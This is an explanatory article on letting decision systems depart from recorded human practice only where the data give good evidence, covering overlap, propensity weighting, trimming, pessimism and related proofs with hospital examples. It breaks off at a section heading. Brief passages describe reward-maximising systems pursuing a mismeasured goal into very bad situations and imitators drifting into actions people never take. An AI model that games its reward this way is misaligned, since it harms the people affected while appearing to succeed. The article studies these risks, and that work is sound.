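# Restricting AI policy changes to where past human behaviour gives good evidence

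## What it means to change a policy only where the evidence is good

Hospitals record which patients received a treatment and how they fared afterwards, and lenders record loans and repayments. A computer system can learn from such records to recommend or make decisions. If it only imitates what people did, it will do about as well as they did. To do better, it has to act differently in some cases, and someone has to predict what will happen in those cases. The records support that prediction if people sometimes acted that way in similar cases, but if they hardly ever did, the prediction is mostly guesswork.

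One response is to let the system depart from human practice only where the records contain good evidence about the alternative. Elsewhere, it copies people or hands the decision to them. Whether this makes the system reliably safe depends partly on what "safe" means and partly on assumptions that cannot be checked from records, however many there are.

The fields that study this problem share a few terms. A state is what the decision-maker knows about the situation at the time, such as a patient's measurements. An action is one of the available options. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the records, usually human practice, including its habits and inconsistencies.

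### Two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, who fall into two groups, A and B, that doctors can tell apart at admission. Doctors gave a drug to half of group A and to almost nobody in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 500 | 10 |
| Recovered with the drug | 300 (60%) | 7 (70%) |
| Untreated patients | 500 | 990 |
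| Recovered without the drug | 250 (50%) | 495 (50%) |
| Apparent gain | 10 points | 20 points |
| 95% interval for recovery with the drug | about 56% to 64% | about 35% to 93% |

The averages alone favour starting with group B, where the drug appears to help twice as much, but that estimate rests on only ten patients. The exact 95% confidence interval for their recovery rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so the drug could be doing serious harm or a great deal of good. Even if it did nothing, seven or more of ten patients would recover about one time in six. The gain in group A is smaller but hard to attribute to chance, because the interval for the difference between treated and untreated patients runs from about 4 to 16 percentage points.

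The propensity is the probability that the behaviour policy takes a given action in a given state. For treatment, it is 0.5 in group A and 0.01 in group B. Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that each action under consideration has a propensity above zero in each state where it may be used. Both groups meet this condition, but 1,000 records are not enough to determine what the drug does in group B, as an unlimited number would be.

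Many proofs therefore assume strict overlap, meaning that the propensity is always at least a fixed distance κ from both 0 and 1. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one available. The bound is proportional to 1/κ², so lowering κ from 0.5 to 0.01 makes it 2,500 times looser for the same number of records.

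### The rule and its fallbacks

A rule that changes policy only where the evidence is good has a coverage test and a fallback. Coverage is how well the recorded data represent the states a new policy would encounter and the actions it would take. The crudest test counts the records of each action. If the hospital requires 100 recorded patients for each option, only group A passes. The new policy then treats everyone in group A, which raises expected recoveries there from 550 to 600 per 1,000, and leaves the policy for group B unchanged.

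*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives an exact form of "leaving alone". The baseline is the existing policy, which the new one must not perform worse than. For every pair of state and action with too few records, the method copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It assigns the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best. In group B, the drug keeps its probability of 1%, and the other 99% goes to no treatment, the only other option, so practice there stays the same. The method assumes access to the baseline's probabilities, which is reasonable when the baseline is software but less so when it is a ward of doctors, whose probabilities have to be estimated.

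Abstaining is another fallback. In the framework of Sawarni and colleagues, a policy can treat, not treat, or abstain and defer to an expert or a default. Their method uses half of the records to find all the policies that perform nearly as well as the best one, then considers abstaining in cases where those policies disagree with the best one. Because the method relies on this disagreement and its proof assumes strict overlap everywhere, it deals more with cases where the two options have similar outcomes than with missing records. The framework also values an abstention at the average outcome of the two options plus a small bonus, which in practice requires an expert who does better than a coin toss.

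The system can also ask a person on the spot. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, imagine something like a doctor who oversees an AI surgeon and takes over in tricky situations. This works only if somebody competent is available in time. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same caution to a whole policy, estimating its coverage first and, if coverage is poor, keeping it out of use until more data arrive. All of these fallbacks give up any benefit the drug would have had for group B.

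### What else has to be true

The overlap condition goes back to *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983), which sets out when a comparison of treated and untreated people is fair outside a randomised trial. Its condition, called strongly ignorable treatment assignment, has two requirements. The first is overlap, which means that the probability of treatment, or propensity, lies strictly between 0 and 1 in every state. The second is that, among people in the same state, who receives the treatment is independent of how each person would fare with it and without it. A properly run randomised trial meets both requirements by design, and the experimenters know the propensities because they set them. With ordinary records, analysts almost always have to estimate the propensities, and they usually cannot know whether the independence requirement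 holds.

That requirement rules out unmeasured confounding. Confounding occurs when something affects both the action and the outcome, which makes the action look better or worse than it is. In *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the example of genes, which may affect both how much people exercise and their risk of heart disease.

Confounding could explain the entire gain in group A. Suppose 500 of the patients are sturdy and 500 are frail, a difference that doctors notice but don't record. Sturdy patients recover 80% of the time and frail ones 30%, with or without the drug. If doctors treat 300 sturdy patients and 200 frail ones, then 60% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated ones, exactly as in the table, although the drug does nothing. Overlap is excellent, with propensities of 0.6 and 0.4. More records would only narrow the interval around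 the wrong answer, and group A would still pass a coverage test.

The recorded outcome also has to be the one that matters. If the hospital counts early discharge as recovery, a drug that gets patients home sooner will look like a success even if it brings half of them back a month later. The danger grows the harder a system pursues the measure. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) warn about this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which concerns reinforcement learning, where a system is trained to maximise a numerical reward. Such a system can end up in very bad situations even if the reward only rarely departs from the designers' aims.

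Finally, conditions have to stay as they were when people made the records. A new strain of the disease would break this assumption, and the new policy itself can break it too. If treating all of group A takes up twice the nursing time, the old recovery rate may no longer hold. Ge and colleagues list two related standard assumptions, that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that a treatment does not come in different versions with different effects. Mistakes here can last because the result of a treatment may take years to assess, as Laroche and colleagues point out.

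### From single decisions to sequences

Many policies govern a series of decisions, in which each action affects the next state. Offline reinforcement learning studies how to learn such policies from fixed records, without further trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this as answering "what if" questions about courses of action that differ from the recorded ones. Its first example is health care, where nobody would try out a half-trained policy on patients. The simplest remedy it mentions for the gap between old and new behaviour is to limit how far the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy, which is the one that produced the records.

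Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform, using data produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that its basic method, which reweights the recorded cases, is right on average if the behaviour policy gives a probability above zero to every action the new policy might take.

This requirement is weaker than textbook overlap, which covers every action in every state. A system confined to well-recorded actions meets it automatically, which is a large part of the restriction's theoretical appeal. It also follows that very consistent human practice gives poor evidence about alternatives. If every doctor follows the same guideline, a million records may contain no case of anything else.

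A policy that makes a series of decisions raises a further difficulty, because it can end up in states that the records do not contain. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish this problem from that of uncovered actions. Treating a patient in group B is a rare action in a familiar state. A patient with a combination of illnesses that no recorded patient had is an uncovered state, and the records contain no evidence about how any action would turn out there, including the usual one. A system may get into such a state by taking an unrecorded action. But chance or an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind acting on a robot, can also put it there even when all its actions were well covered. Ordinary training does not address how the system behaves in these states, so one deviation can lead to larger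 ones.

Copying people is a weak fallback in a state that the records don't cover, since there is nothing to copy. Levine and colleagues present a result about a system that imitates flawless decisions and errs in 1% of the states that the records do cover. Leaving a constant aside, the best possible guarantee on its total errors grows with the square of the number of decisions. Over 100 decisions it allows 100 errors, so every decision could be wrong. If the expert also shows the right action in the states that the system gets into, the figure falls to 1.

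Steier concludes from the same problem that consistent improvement from the data alone is impossible when the behaviour policy never visits some of the states that the best policy passes through. That seems too strong if it rules out any improvement, since a gain like the one in group A could still be available elsewhere. But finding the best policy from the data alone is impossible in this case.

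### Three meanings of "safe"

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term". At least three meanings matter here, and each needs its own argument.

Under a guarantee of safe policy improvement, there is a high probability that the new policy's expected (average) result is at least the baseline's minus a stated margin. If the other assumptions hold, treating everyone in group A comfortably meets this standard.

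However, a drug with a good average result can still cause rare disasters. If the drug kills one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 treated patients in group A dies from it. Ruling out such a danger takes far more records than comparing two recovery rates, so a coverage test designed for that comparison gives little assurance against rare disasters.

Safety in this second sense means avoiding catastrophes, which are errors that nobody can repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no learner can tell which is which. Their solution is to let the system ask a mentor for help, and they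 prove that it can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. The proof assumes that lessons carry over between similar states, which overlap does not guarantee. The bound on the average shortfall also shrinks slowly. If ten measurements describe a state, halving the bound would take roughly a million times as many decisions.

In the third sense, a safe system does nothing that a person would not do. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a version of this for an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and, with the leftover probability, asks the human for more data. If an event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting instead has an upper limit. The imitator also copies human mistakes, so a faithful one would go on treating only half of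 group A.

Keeping a reward-seeking system close to an ordinary imitator gives much weaker protection. Cohen and colleagues argue that in an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator has to leave some probability on actions the person would never take, because it has seen too little to rule them out. If it gives such an action a 1% probability, a system that takes the action 1% of the time matches the imitator perfectly but still does something the person never does. They propose instead keeping the system close to an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. The ideal version requires too much computation, so they could not test it.

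Even treating all of group A, the well-supported change, may fail in this third sense. The doctors who withheld the drug from half of those patients may have had reasons they did not record. If so, treating everyone in the group will eventually give the drug to someone no doctor would have treated.

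## How coverage is measured

With only two groups of patients, the hospital could measure coverage by counting. But real records describe each patient by dozens of measurements, so almost no two patients are in exactly the same state, and most counts would be zero or one. Analysts therefore estimate coverage with statistical models, and their modelling choices affect which decisions a system may change.

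### Never and hardly ever

A structural violation of overlap occurs when people never take an action in some state, perhaps because a guideline forbids it. The propensity there is zero, and no amount of data from the same practice can show what the action does. A practical violation occurs when people take the action, but too rarely to estimate its effect precisely from the available records. Group B has a practical violation. With 100 times as many patients, 1,000 would have had the drug, and the interval for their recovery rate would shrink from 58 percentage points wide to about 6.

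More records therefore fix a practical violation but not a structural one. To learn about an action that nobody takes in a given state, researchers have to run an experiment or assume that its effect carries over from similar states where people do take it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also mentions a philosophical difficulty. If a patient could never have received a treatment, it is hard to say what "how they would have fared with it" means.

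Records alone may not show which kind of violation has occurred. If none of 1,000 similar patients received the drug, the propensity may be zero, but a propensity of 0.3% would also give that result one time in twenty. To tell these cases apart, someone who knows the ward has to explain why none of the patients received the drug.

### Propensities, trimming and overlap weights

For single decisions, analysts usually start with a model that predicts each patient's chance of treatment, or propensity, from their recorded characteristics. They then plot the estimated propensities of treated and untreated patients together. Overlap is good where the plot shows many patients from both groups, and poor near 0 and 1, where nearly everyone belongs to one group. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) reanalysed the records of 5,735 critically ill patients,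 of whom 2,184 had a catheter passed into the heart within a day of admission. Most patients who had the procedure had propensities above 0.5, and most of the others were below it.

The plot is readable because it reduces all the characteristics to one number. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of deaths from severe sepsis, points out that scatterplots of the characteristics themselves show overlap easily when there are only a few, but that strong overlap is hard to obtain with even a moderate number. A weaker standard, also hard to meet with many characteristics, requires only that each patient lie within the region spanned by patients who received the other option, so that a prediction interpolates between known cases instead of extrapolating beyond them.

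Inverse-propensity weighting uses the propensities to estimate the effect of treatment for everybody in the records. Each treated patient has a weight of 1 divided by the propensity, and each untreated patient has a weight of 1 divided by the probability of going untreated. A treated patient has a weight of 2 in group A and 100 in group B, so the ten treated patients in group B together have as much weight as the 500 in group A.

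Effective sample size shows how much information is lost when records are weighted unequally. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, or (Σw)² / Σw². It equals the actual number of records when all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to dominate. The hospital's 510 treated patients have an effective sample size of 2,000² / 102,000, or about 39.

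Trimming avoids the large weights by removing patients whose propensities are close to 0 or 1. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, worked out which subset of patients gives the most precise estimate of the average effect. They found that the simple rule of discarding everyone with an estimated propensity outside 0.1 to 0.9 comes close to the best choice in a wide range of cases.

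Li and colleagues propose overlap weights instead. Each patient is weighted by the probability of having received the other option, so a treated patient gets 0.5 in group A and 0.99 in group B. Weights never exceed 1, so no patient is counted as a hundred. The resulting average gives more weight to the kinds of patients whom doctors treat about half the time. If outcomes vary equally with and without treatment, no other weighting of this type gives a more precise estimate in large samples.

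Applied to the hospital's records, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Whom the answer is about | Estimated gain | Approximate 95% margin | Effective number of treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting | Groups A and B equally | 15 points | ±15 | 39 |
| Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | Group A only | 10 points | ±6 | 500 |
| Overlap weights | 96% group A, 4% group B | 10.4 points | ±6 | 501 |

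The margins are narrower because the estimate covers a different group of people. An earlier version of Crump and colleagues' paper, from 2006, was titled *Moving the Goalposts*. According to Huling and Wolfson (2024), researchers can either keep the original population and risk high variance and considerable bias, or reduce the variance by changing the population.

A system that may change policy only where the evidence is good can use a changed study population, as long as it changes the policy only for people in that population. Trimming suits this purpose because it either includes or excludes each patient. Overlap weights are good for estimating an average effect, but they draw no such boundary, and a positive average does not show that a particular patient belongs to a well-covered group.

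A propensity cut-off also doesn't account for the number of records. If 5% of 100,000 similar patients received a drug, the 0.1 rule discards all 5,000 treated cases, even though that is plenty to learn from. The same rule would keep a group of eight patients if four of them were treated.

The choice of cut-off can change the estimate substantially. Li and colleagues compared the yearly health spending of white and Hispanic Americans with similar characteristics, a descriptive comparison that raises the same problem of overlap. The estimated difference was $512 with everyone included. It was $446 after they discarded people with propensities outside 0.01 to 0.99, $1,247 with limits of 0.05 and 0.95, and $1,166 with limits of 0.1 and 0.9. They see no strong theoretical reason to prefer any one cut-off. In their comparison of white and Asian Americans, inverse weighting gave one woman almost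 a third of the total weight of the 1,522 Asian respondents, because her body mass index was very unusual in that group.

The catheter study was less sensitive to the choice of population. Its adjusted estimates of how much the procedure lowered 30-day survival all fell between 5.8 and 6.8 percentage points. This agreement does not rule out that doctors chose the procedure for patients who were sicker in ways the records do not show.

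### A harmful drug or a lack of data?

A coverage check can change how a result is read. In *WHEN NOT TO TRUST RWE*, a 2026 conference abstract about "real-world evidence", Tiwari and Gupta used the records of 5,713 intensive-care patients to study hydrocortisone, a steroid, for septic shock. Using inverse-propensity weighting, they estimated that mortality was 8.8 percentage points higher with the drug. But the effective sample size of the treated group was only 17% of its actual size, and 15 of 31 characteristics still differed noticeably between the groups after weighting. The estimate extrapolated beyond the patients for whom the records allowed a fair comparison.

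With overlap weights, all 31 characteristics were balanced and the effective sample size rose to 81%. The estimated increase in mortality fell to 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 1.8 to an increase of 10.9. Tiwari and Gupta overstate this result when they conclude that the first method gave a "qualitatively wrong" signal of harm, which the second reversed. Both estimates are increases in mortality, the first lies inside the interval of the second, and they concern different populations. The diagnostics still show that the first estimate was a poor basis for a decision.

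The abstract also projects the effect onto four groups of Asian patients. The projections suggested a benefit of 4.1 to 11.9 points, but the effective sample size was 1.8% to 3.0%, so an automatic check labelled the results exploratory only.

### Why more detail means less overlap

Recording more about each patient makes overlap harder. Suppose doctors treat half of all patients, and each of several unrelated yes-or-no characteristics occurs in 55% of treated patients and 45% of untreated ones. Each one alone predicts treatment only weakly. With ten such characteristics, every propensity lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 removes nobody. But the small differences add up. With 100 characteristics, trimming removes about half of the patients, and with 400 it removes about 93%, because the characteristics together nearly determine who gets treated.

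D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Under strict overlap, the average difference between the treated and untreated groups' means must shrink towards zero as characteristics are added, unless the characteristics are strongly correlated. If half of the patients receive treatment, all propensities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the characteristics are unrelated, the average difference can be at most 2.67 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of characteristics. That limit is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 characteristics and 0.027 with 10,000. Strict overlap across thousands of characteristics therefore requires the two groups to be almost as alike as those in a randomised trial.

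Trimming does not solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of patients left after trimming is at most the error rate of the best possible prediction of who gets treated, divided by the cut-off. If that prediction is wrong 2% of the time, a cut-off of 0.1 leaves at most 20% of patients.

Leaving characteristics out improves overlap but brings back confounding. Recording which of the hospital's patients are frail would reduce overlap only slightly. But doctors may respond to dozens of such characteristics, and each one added to the records makes their choices more predictable and so reduces overlap. A coverage test is easier to pass when the records contain less, so a good result may only mean that the records omit the reasons for treatment.

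D'Amour and colleagues discuss several ways around this problem, all of which need further assumptions or knowledge. The propensity may depend on only a few characteristics, in which case overlap in those is enough, or the outcome may depend on only a few. The treatment may also have the same effect on everyone, so that a result from well-covered patients applies to the rest. Analysts can also drop characteristics that predict treatment but are related to the outcome only through it, if they know which ones these are. Assuming the same effect for everyone would let a system treat group B based on results from group A, which the restriction is meant to prevent.

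### Coverage over a series of decisions

When a policy makes a series of decisions, the simplest measure of coverage is a visit count, the number of times each combination of state and action occurs in the records. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (Simha, Ortholand et al., 2026) adapts this to the question of when patients should leave intensive care. At each 12-hour step, the match count is the number of patients whose treatment so far is compatible with a proposed strategy and for whom the clinicians' next decision also matches it. The coverage rate is the match count divided by the number of patients whose treatment was compatible up to that step.

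A study of 82,480 admissions by Simha and colleagues shows that a high overall coverage rate can hide a lack of matches for one type of decision. One strategy discharged patients only when 15 signs, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, were all within set limits. It had more than 10,000 matches and a coverage rate above 0.6, but nearly all the matches were decisions not to discharge. When the researchers counted discharges separately, they found no matches. Their simulation still estimated 90-day mortality under the strategy at 86%, compared with about 20% in the actual records. They suspect that the model was too extreme for long stays.

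A second, more lenient strategy appeared to lower mortality by 1.2 percentage points, a statistically significant improvement. It had 3,476 matching discharges in the first 12 hours, but fewer than ten at each later step. Both strategies would have passed a check of total coverage alone.

Importance weights take the whole series of decisions into account. At each decision, an analyst divides the probability of the recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. A trajectory is the record of one patient from start to finish, and its weight is the product of these ratios. Suppose a policy prescribes one action every four hours for three days, which makes 18 decisions, and clinicians choose the prescribed action half the time, independently at each decision. The probability that a trajectory matches the policy throughout is ½¹⁸, or one in 262,144. A matching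 trajectory has a weight of 262,144, and every other trajectory has a weight of zero. A hospital with 10,000 trajectories would probably have no match.

The number of matching trajectories rises quickly as agreement increases. With 80% agreement at each decision, about 180 of 10,000 trajectories would match throughout, and with 90% about 1,500 would. If the matching trajectories all have the same weight, those numbers are also the effective sample sizes. Some estimators weight each outcome only by the decisions that came before it, which leaves more usable data for the early steps.

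Limiting how far the policy moves at each step also keeps the weights small. *LEARNING MULTI-AGENT ORCHESTRATION* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) does this for a program that decides which of several language-model agents should work next. The paper defines overlap as an upper limit on the ratio at each step, and its method keeps each ratio within a chosen distance of 1. If no ratio exceeds 1.1, the weight after 18 decisions is at most about 5.6. But the policy can then make an action at most 10% more likely than before, so it has to improve through small updates, each with new data.

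Effective sample size does not account for missing records, because it reflects only how evenly the available records are weighted. If the ten treated patients in group B had never received the drug, every treated patient would have the same weight, and the effective sample size would rise from 39 to 500, or 100% of the treated group, even though coverage would be worse. Effective sample size therefore needs a separate check for actions that never occur.

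The concentrability coefficient does reflect missing actions. For each step, state and action, divide how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action by how often the behaviour policy does. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy would give a certain drug to a certain kind of patient in 20% of cases and clinicians did so in 0.5%, the coefficient is at least 40, and the records contain one-fortieth as many such cases as the new policy would have produced. If clinicians never did so, the coefficient is infinite. Steier defines it for the best possible policy, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice analysts estimate it for a candidate policy. Many proofs about sequences of decisions require the coefficient to be finite.

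The coefficient can be far smaller than the trajectory weights because it pools all patients who reach the same state, whatever happened to them earlier. If treatment had no effect on a patient's next state, the policy that clinicians match half the time would have a coefficient of 2, although its trajectory weights would still reach 262,144. Pooling is valid only if the state includes everything in the past that affects the future. If that means the full history of treatment, patients with different histories cannot be pooled and the coefficient is 262,144 again. The dilemma about recording more characteristics therefore also applies to sequences.

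### Estimating what people would have done

When people made the recorded decisions, the propensity in the denominator of all these ratios is an estimate. The model that produces it needs to be well calibrated. For example, among cases where it gives a 20% chance of treatment, about 20% should actually have received it. A model can predict the most likely action well and still be badly calibrated.

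Small errors in the estimated probabilities compound over a series of decisions. Suppose clinicians take an action half the time, but the model estimates 45%. A trajectory in which they take it at all 18 decisions then gets a weight 6.7 times too large. Some estimators divide by the total weight, which cancels an error common to all trajectories, but errors that differ between patients remain. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of such errors in a simple simulated navigation task with 15 steps. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could shift the estimated value of a policy by more than 50%.

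One study compared four models of how doctors treat sepsis, with 25 possible combinations of drug doses. The neural network put about 21% of the probability on the wrong doses for the least sick patients and about 43% for the sickest. A much simpler method, which looks up how doctors treated similar patients, put 13% and 20% on the wrong doses. The reference for these comparisons was also an average over similar patients, which may have favoured the simpler method. But the simpler method also gave more accurate estimates of policies' values when the estimator relied on importance weights alone. When the estimator also used a model of outcomes, the choice between them made almost no difference.

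The neural network did worst for the sickest patients, who were also the smallest group. A coverage test matters most for these patients, and a calibration error can distort the test as well as the estimate. For example, a patient whose true propensity is 0.01 passes the 0.1 rule if the model returns 0.12.

As a basic check, Li and colleagues suggest sorting patients into ten groups by estimated propensity and comparing the predicted and actual treatment rates in each. This catches broad errors but can miss errors in a small subgroup if they average out. They also warn that richer models produce propensities closer to 0 and 1, and that a model that perfectly separates treated from untreated patients leaves no overlap. Two competent analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same patient is well covered.

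### Where to draw the line

A system needs a cut-off below which it leaves human practice alone. Several authors propose one:

| Measure | Proposed cut-off | Proposed by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Keep 0.1 to 0.9 | Crump and colleagues | Close to the most precise estimate of an average effect |
| Effective sample size as a share of matching records | Warn below 0.3 | Simha and colleagues | No derivation given |
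| Effective sample size | At least 200 at every step | Steier | Practical default |
| 99th percentile of the weights | At most 30 | Steier | Practical default |
| Concentrability coefficient | Below 30 reasonable, 30 to 100 caution, above 100 do not improve the policy | Steier | Rule of thumb |

Only the propensity rule comes from a derivation, and it aims for precision, which is not the same as avoiding harm. Steier says that the thresholds for effective sample size and weights are not sharp theoretical limits and that higher stakes call for stricter ones. His worked example is a small grid world with 5,000 recorded episodes, where a candidate policy fails with an effective sample size of 74. After 200 more episodes, collected with a slightly randomised version of that policy, the effective sample size is 312 and the policy passes. The example illustrates the procedure but does not test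 whether the cut-off separates good policies from bad, because it does not compare policies just above and just below it. It also relies on trying out a policy that has just failed the test, which a hospital could hardly do.

Some of the measures also depend on how they are computed. Steier's test estimates which states a candidate policy would reach by simulating it in a model learned from the same records, so the simulation is partly a guess in states with few records. The test also caps large weights before computing the 99th percentile of the weights, so no policy could fail that part if the cap were 30 or less.

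A cut-off expressed as a share is hard to defend without the number of records. An effective sample size of 10% means 1,000 records out of 10,000 but only 20 out of 200. In the intensive-care study, a strategy of discharging everyone on the third day had a coverage rate of only about 0.2 at discharge, but 3,321 patients still matched it. That is enough to estimate mortality precisely, but only for the kind of patient doctors were willing to discharge by then. The same objection applies to the concentrability coefficient. With a coefficient of 30, a million records may be plenty, but 300 are almost certainly too few.

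A better-founded cut-off would be based on how precise an estimate the decision needs. An effective sample size of 200 gives a margin of about 7 percentage points for a recovery rate near 50%. If a change is worth making only when the rate is known to within 2 points, the effective sample size needs to be about 2,400. Rare harms require an even larger sample.

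## Proofs and simulations for single decisions

A fixed cut-off sorts actions into covered and uncovered before anyone compares policies. Another approach compares all the policies and penalises each one for how uncertain its estimate is. Researchers have developed this second approach most fully for single decisions, where each patient gets one treatment and the choice does not affect which patient comes next.

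### Why the highest estimate is often a lucky one

Suppose a hospital has given one common drug to 500 patients and each of 20 rare drugs to ten patients. The common drug cures 60% of patients and every rare drug cures 50%, but nobody knows this. An analyst recommends the drug with the highest observed recovery rate.

As with group B earlier, each rare drug has about a one-in-six chance of showing at least seven recoveries in ten. With 20 rare drugs, the chance that at least one does this well is about 98%, and the best-looking one will typically show eight recoveries in ten. The analyst will therefore almost always recommend a rare drug, and the recovery rate will fall by ten points.

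Each of the 21 estimates is right on average, but choosing the highest favours estimates that are too high by chance. Small samples produce the largest errors, so the chosen action tends to be one with few records. Collecting more records of the common drug would not help, because the errors are in the other 20 estimates.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, call this way of choosing "greedy". They show that the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most the underestimate of the best policy's value plus the overestimate of the chosen policy's value. The overestimate is harder to control, since a policy may have been chosen because its estimate was far too high. Proofs about greedy methods usually deal with this by assuming that every action, including those no good policy would take, has a propensity above some minimum.

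### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimism means choosing a policy by a lower confidence bound on its value instead of the estimate itself. Researchers first developed the idea for sequences of decisions. For single decisions, Jin and colleagues choose the policy π with the highest score

Q̂(π) − R(π),

where Q̂(π) is the policy's estimated value and R(π) is a margin of error that is wider for poorly covered policies.

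The table applies this to the hospital's drugs. The bounds account for 21 comparisons, so they all hold simultaneously with at least 95% probability.

| Drug | Recovered | Lower bound | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 300 of 500 (60%) | 54% | 60% |
| Rare, with eight recoveries | 8 of 10 (80%) | 32% | 50% |
| Rare, with nine recoveries | 9 of 10 (90%) | 42% | 50% |
| Rare, with ten recoveries | 10 of 10 (100%) | 55% | 50% |

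A rare drug is now chosen only if all ten of its patients recovered. There is about a 2% chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 drugs.

A short proof shows that pessimism works. Suppose that every policy's estimate is within its own margin of the true value, and that the best policy has a true value of 60 and a margin of 6. Its estimate is then at least 54, and its score, which is the estimate minus the margin, is at least 48. The chosen policy has the highest score, so its score is also at least 48, and its true value is at least as high as its score. The loss is therefore at most 12, or twice the best policy's margin. This bound does not depend on the other policies' margins, however wide they are.

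The guarantee therefore requires good coverage only of the best policy, and nobody has to know in advance which policy that is. If the best policy is poorly covered, the learned policy's loss relative to any other candidate is still at most twice that candidate's margin. One candidate might take whichever action people usually take in each state. That candidate has good coverage almost by definition, so the learned policy cannot do much worse than it.

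When the propensities are known, the margin can be calculated from them. Its main factor is the square root of the sum of 1/propensity over all records, divided by the number of records. For 1,000 patients, this is 0.045 if the policy's actions have a propensity of 0.5 and 0.32 if they have a propensity of 0.01. The method multiplies the result by a factor β, which grows with the flexibility of the set of policies, because a policy is more likely to look good by chance when there are more to choose from.

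Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1, the best policy's actions have a propensity of at least C, and there are T records. Then every method has an average loss of at least 0.12 × √(d/CT) on some problem, where d measures the flexibility of the set of policies. Pessimism matches this rate up to constant and logarithmic factors, so no method can improve on its worst-case loss by more than those factors.

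The constants matter a great deal in practice, though. Suppose there are two options, each with a propensity of 0.5, and the candidate policies treat a patient when a weighted sum of nine measurements exceeds a cut-off, which makes d equal to 10. With 10,000 records, the lower bound is about 0.005. But at 95% confidence, the theorem's upper bound on the loss doesn't fall below 1 until there are about 230,000 records, and it reaches 0.05 only at about 130 million. The proof supports pessimism as a principle, but its guarantee is too loose for a hospital to use to certify a policy.

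### The need for known propensities

The proof also assumes that the propensities are known exactly. This is realistic for randomised trials and for software that stored its probabilities, but rarely for human decisions.

An error in the propensity affects the margin as well as the estimate. If an action's true propensity is 0.01 but a model puts it at 0.12, the main component of the margin is about 3.5 times too small. The method would then understate the uncertainty about the kind of action it is supposed to avoid.

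Jin and colleagues expect that an extension to estimated propensities would be "highly nontrivial". Actions with very low propensities rarely appear in the records, so the errors in their estimated propensities are hard to judge. The standard arguments that such errors do little harm assume good overlap everywhere, the assumption that pessimism was meant to remove.

### Tests of pessimism

The simplest simulations by Jin and colleagues have five actions and no patient characteristics. In one setup, the behaviour policy takes the best action 90% of the time and the second best 1% of the time. The greedy method often misses the best action because its estimate for the second best is noisy, while the pessimistic method usually finds the best action. In another setup, the behaviour policy takes the best action 10% of the time and a slightly worse one 80% of the time. Both methods tend to miss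 the best action, but the pessimistic method tends to choose the slightly worse one, which the data cover well. When all five actions are equally common, the two methods perform about equally well.

In simulations with ten actions, the researchers alternated between periods when the better actions were common and periods when they were rare. A small pessimism penalty beat the greedy method, but a large one did harm. When the better actions were rare throughout, both methods did poorly.

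The researchers also tested data from Thompson sampling, an algorithm that tries each action according to how likely it seems to be the best. As it learns, it takes the apparently worse actions less often. In some of these tests, the greedy method did worse with more records, because the later records contained so few examples of those actions. Pessimism was more reliable, although its results sometimes depended heavily on the size of the penalty.

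Finally, they used 33 real classification datasets from OpenML, a public collection for machine learning. Each item in these datasets has a correct label. The researchers treated each label as an action, gave a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other, and added noise. A Thompson sampling program then produced the records. Pessimism beat the greedy method on many of the datasets, with the largest gains where the propensities of some actions could shrink quickly. Where they shrank slowly, the two methods did about equally well.

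These tests support the main claim that pessimism helps when good actions are well covered and bad ones are not. But no person made any of the recorded decisions, the propensities were known, and there was no confounding. The tested version also differs from the one in the proof. In the nine-measurement example with 10,000 records, the theorem requires a β of about 150, but the experiments used values between 0.1 and 15. On the 33 datasets, the program chose the β that did best on held-out records, which is a sensible way to get good performance, but the guarantee does not cover it.

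### Shifting the odds of what people already do

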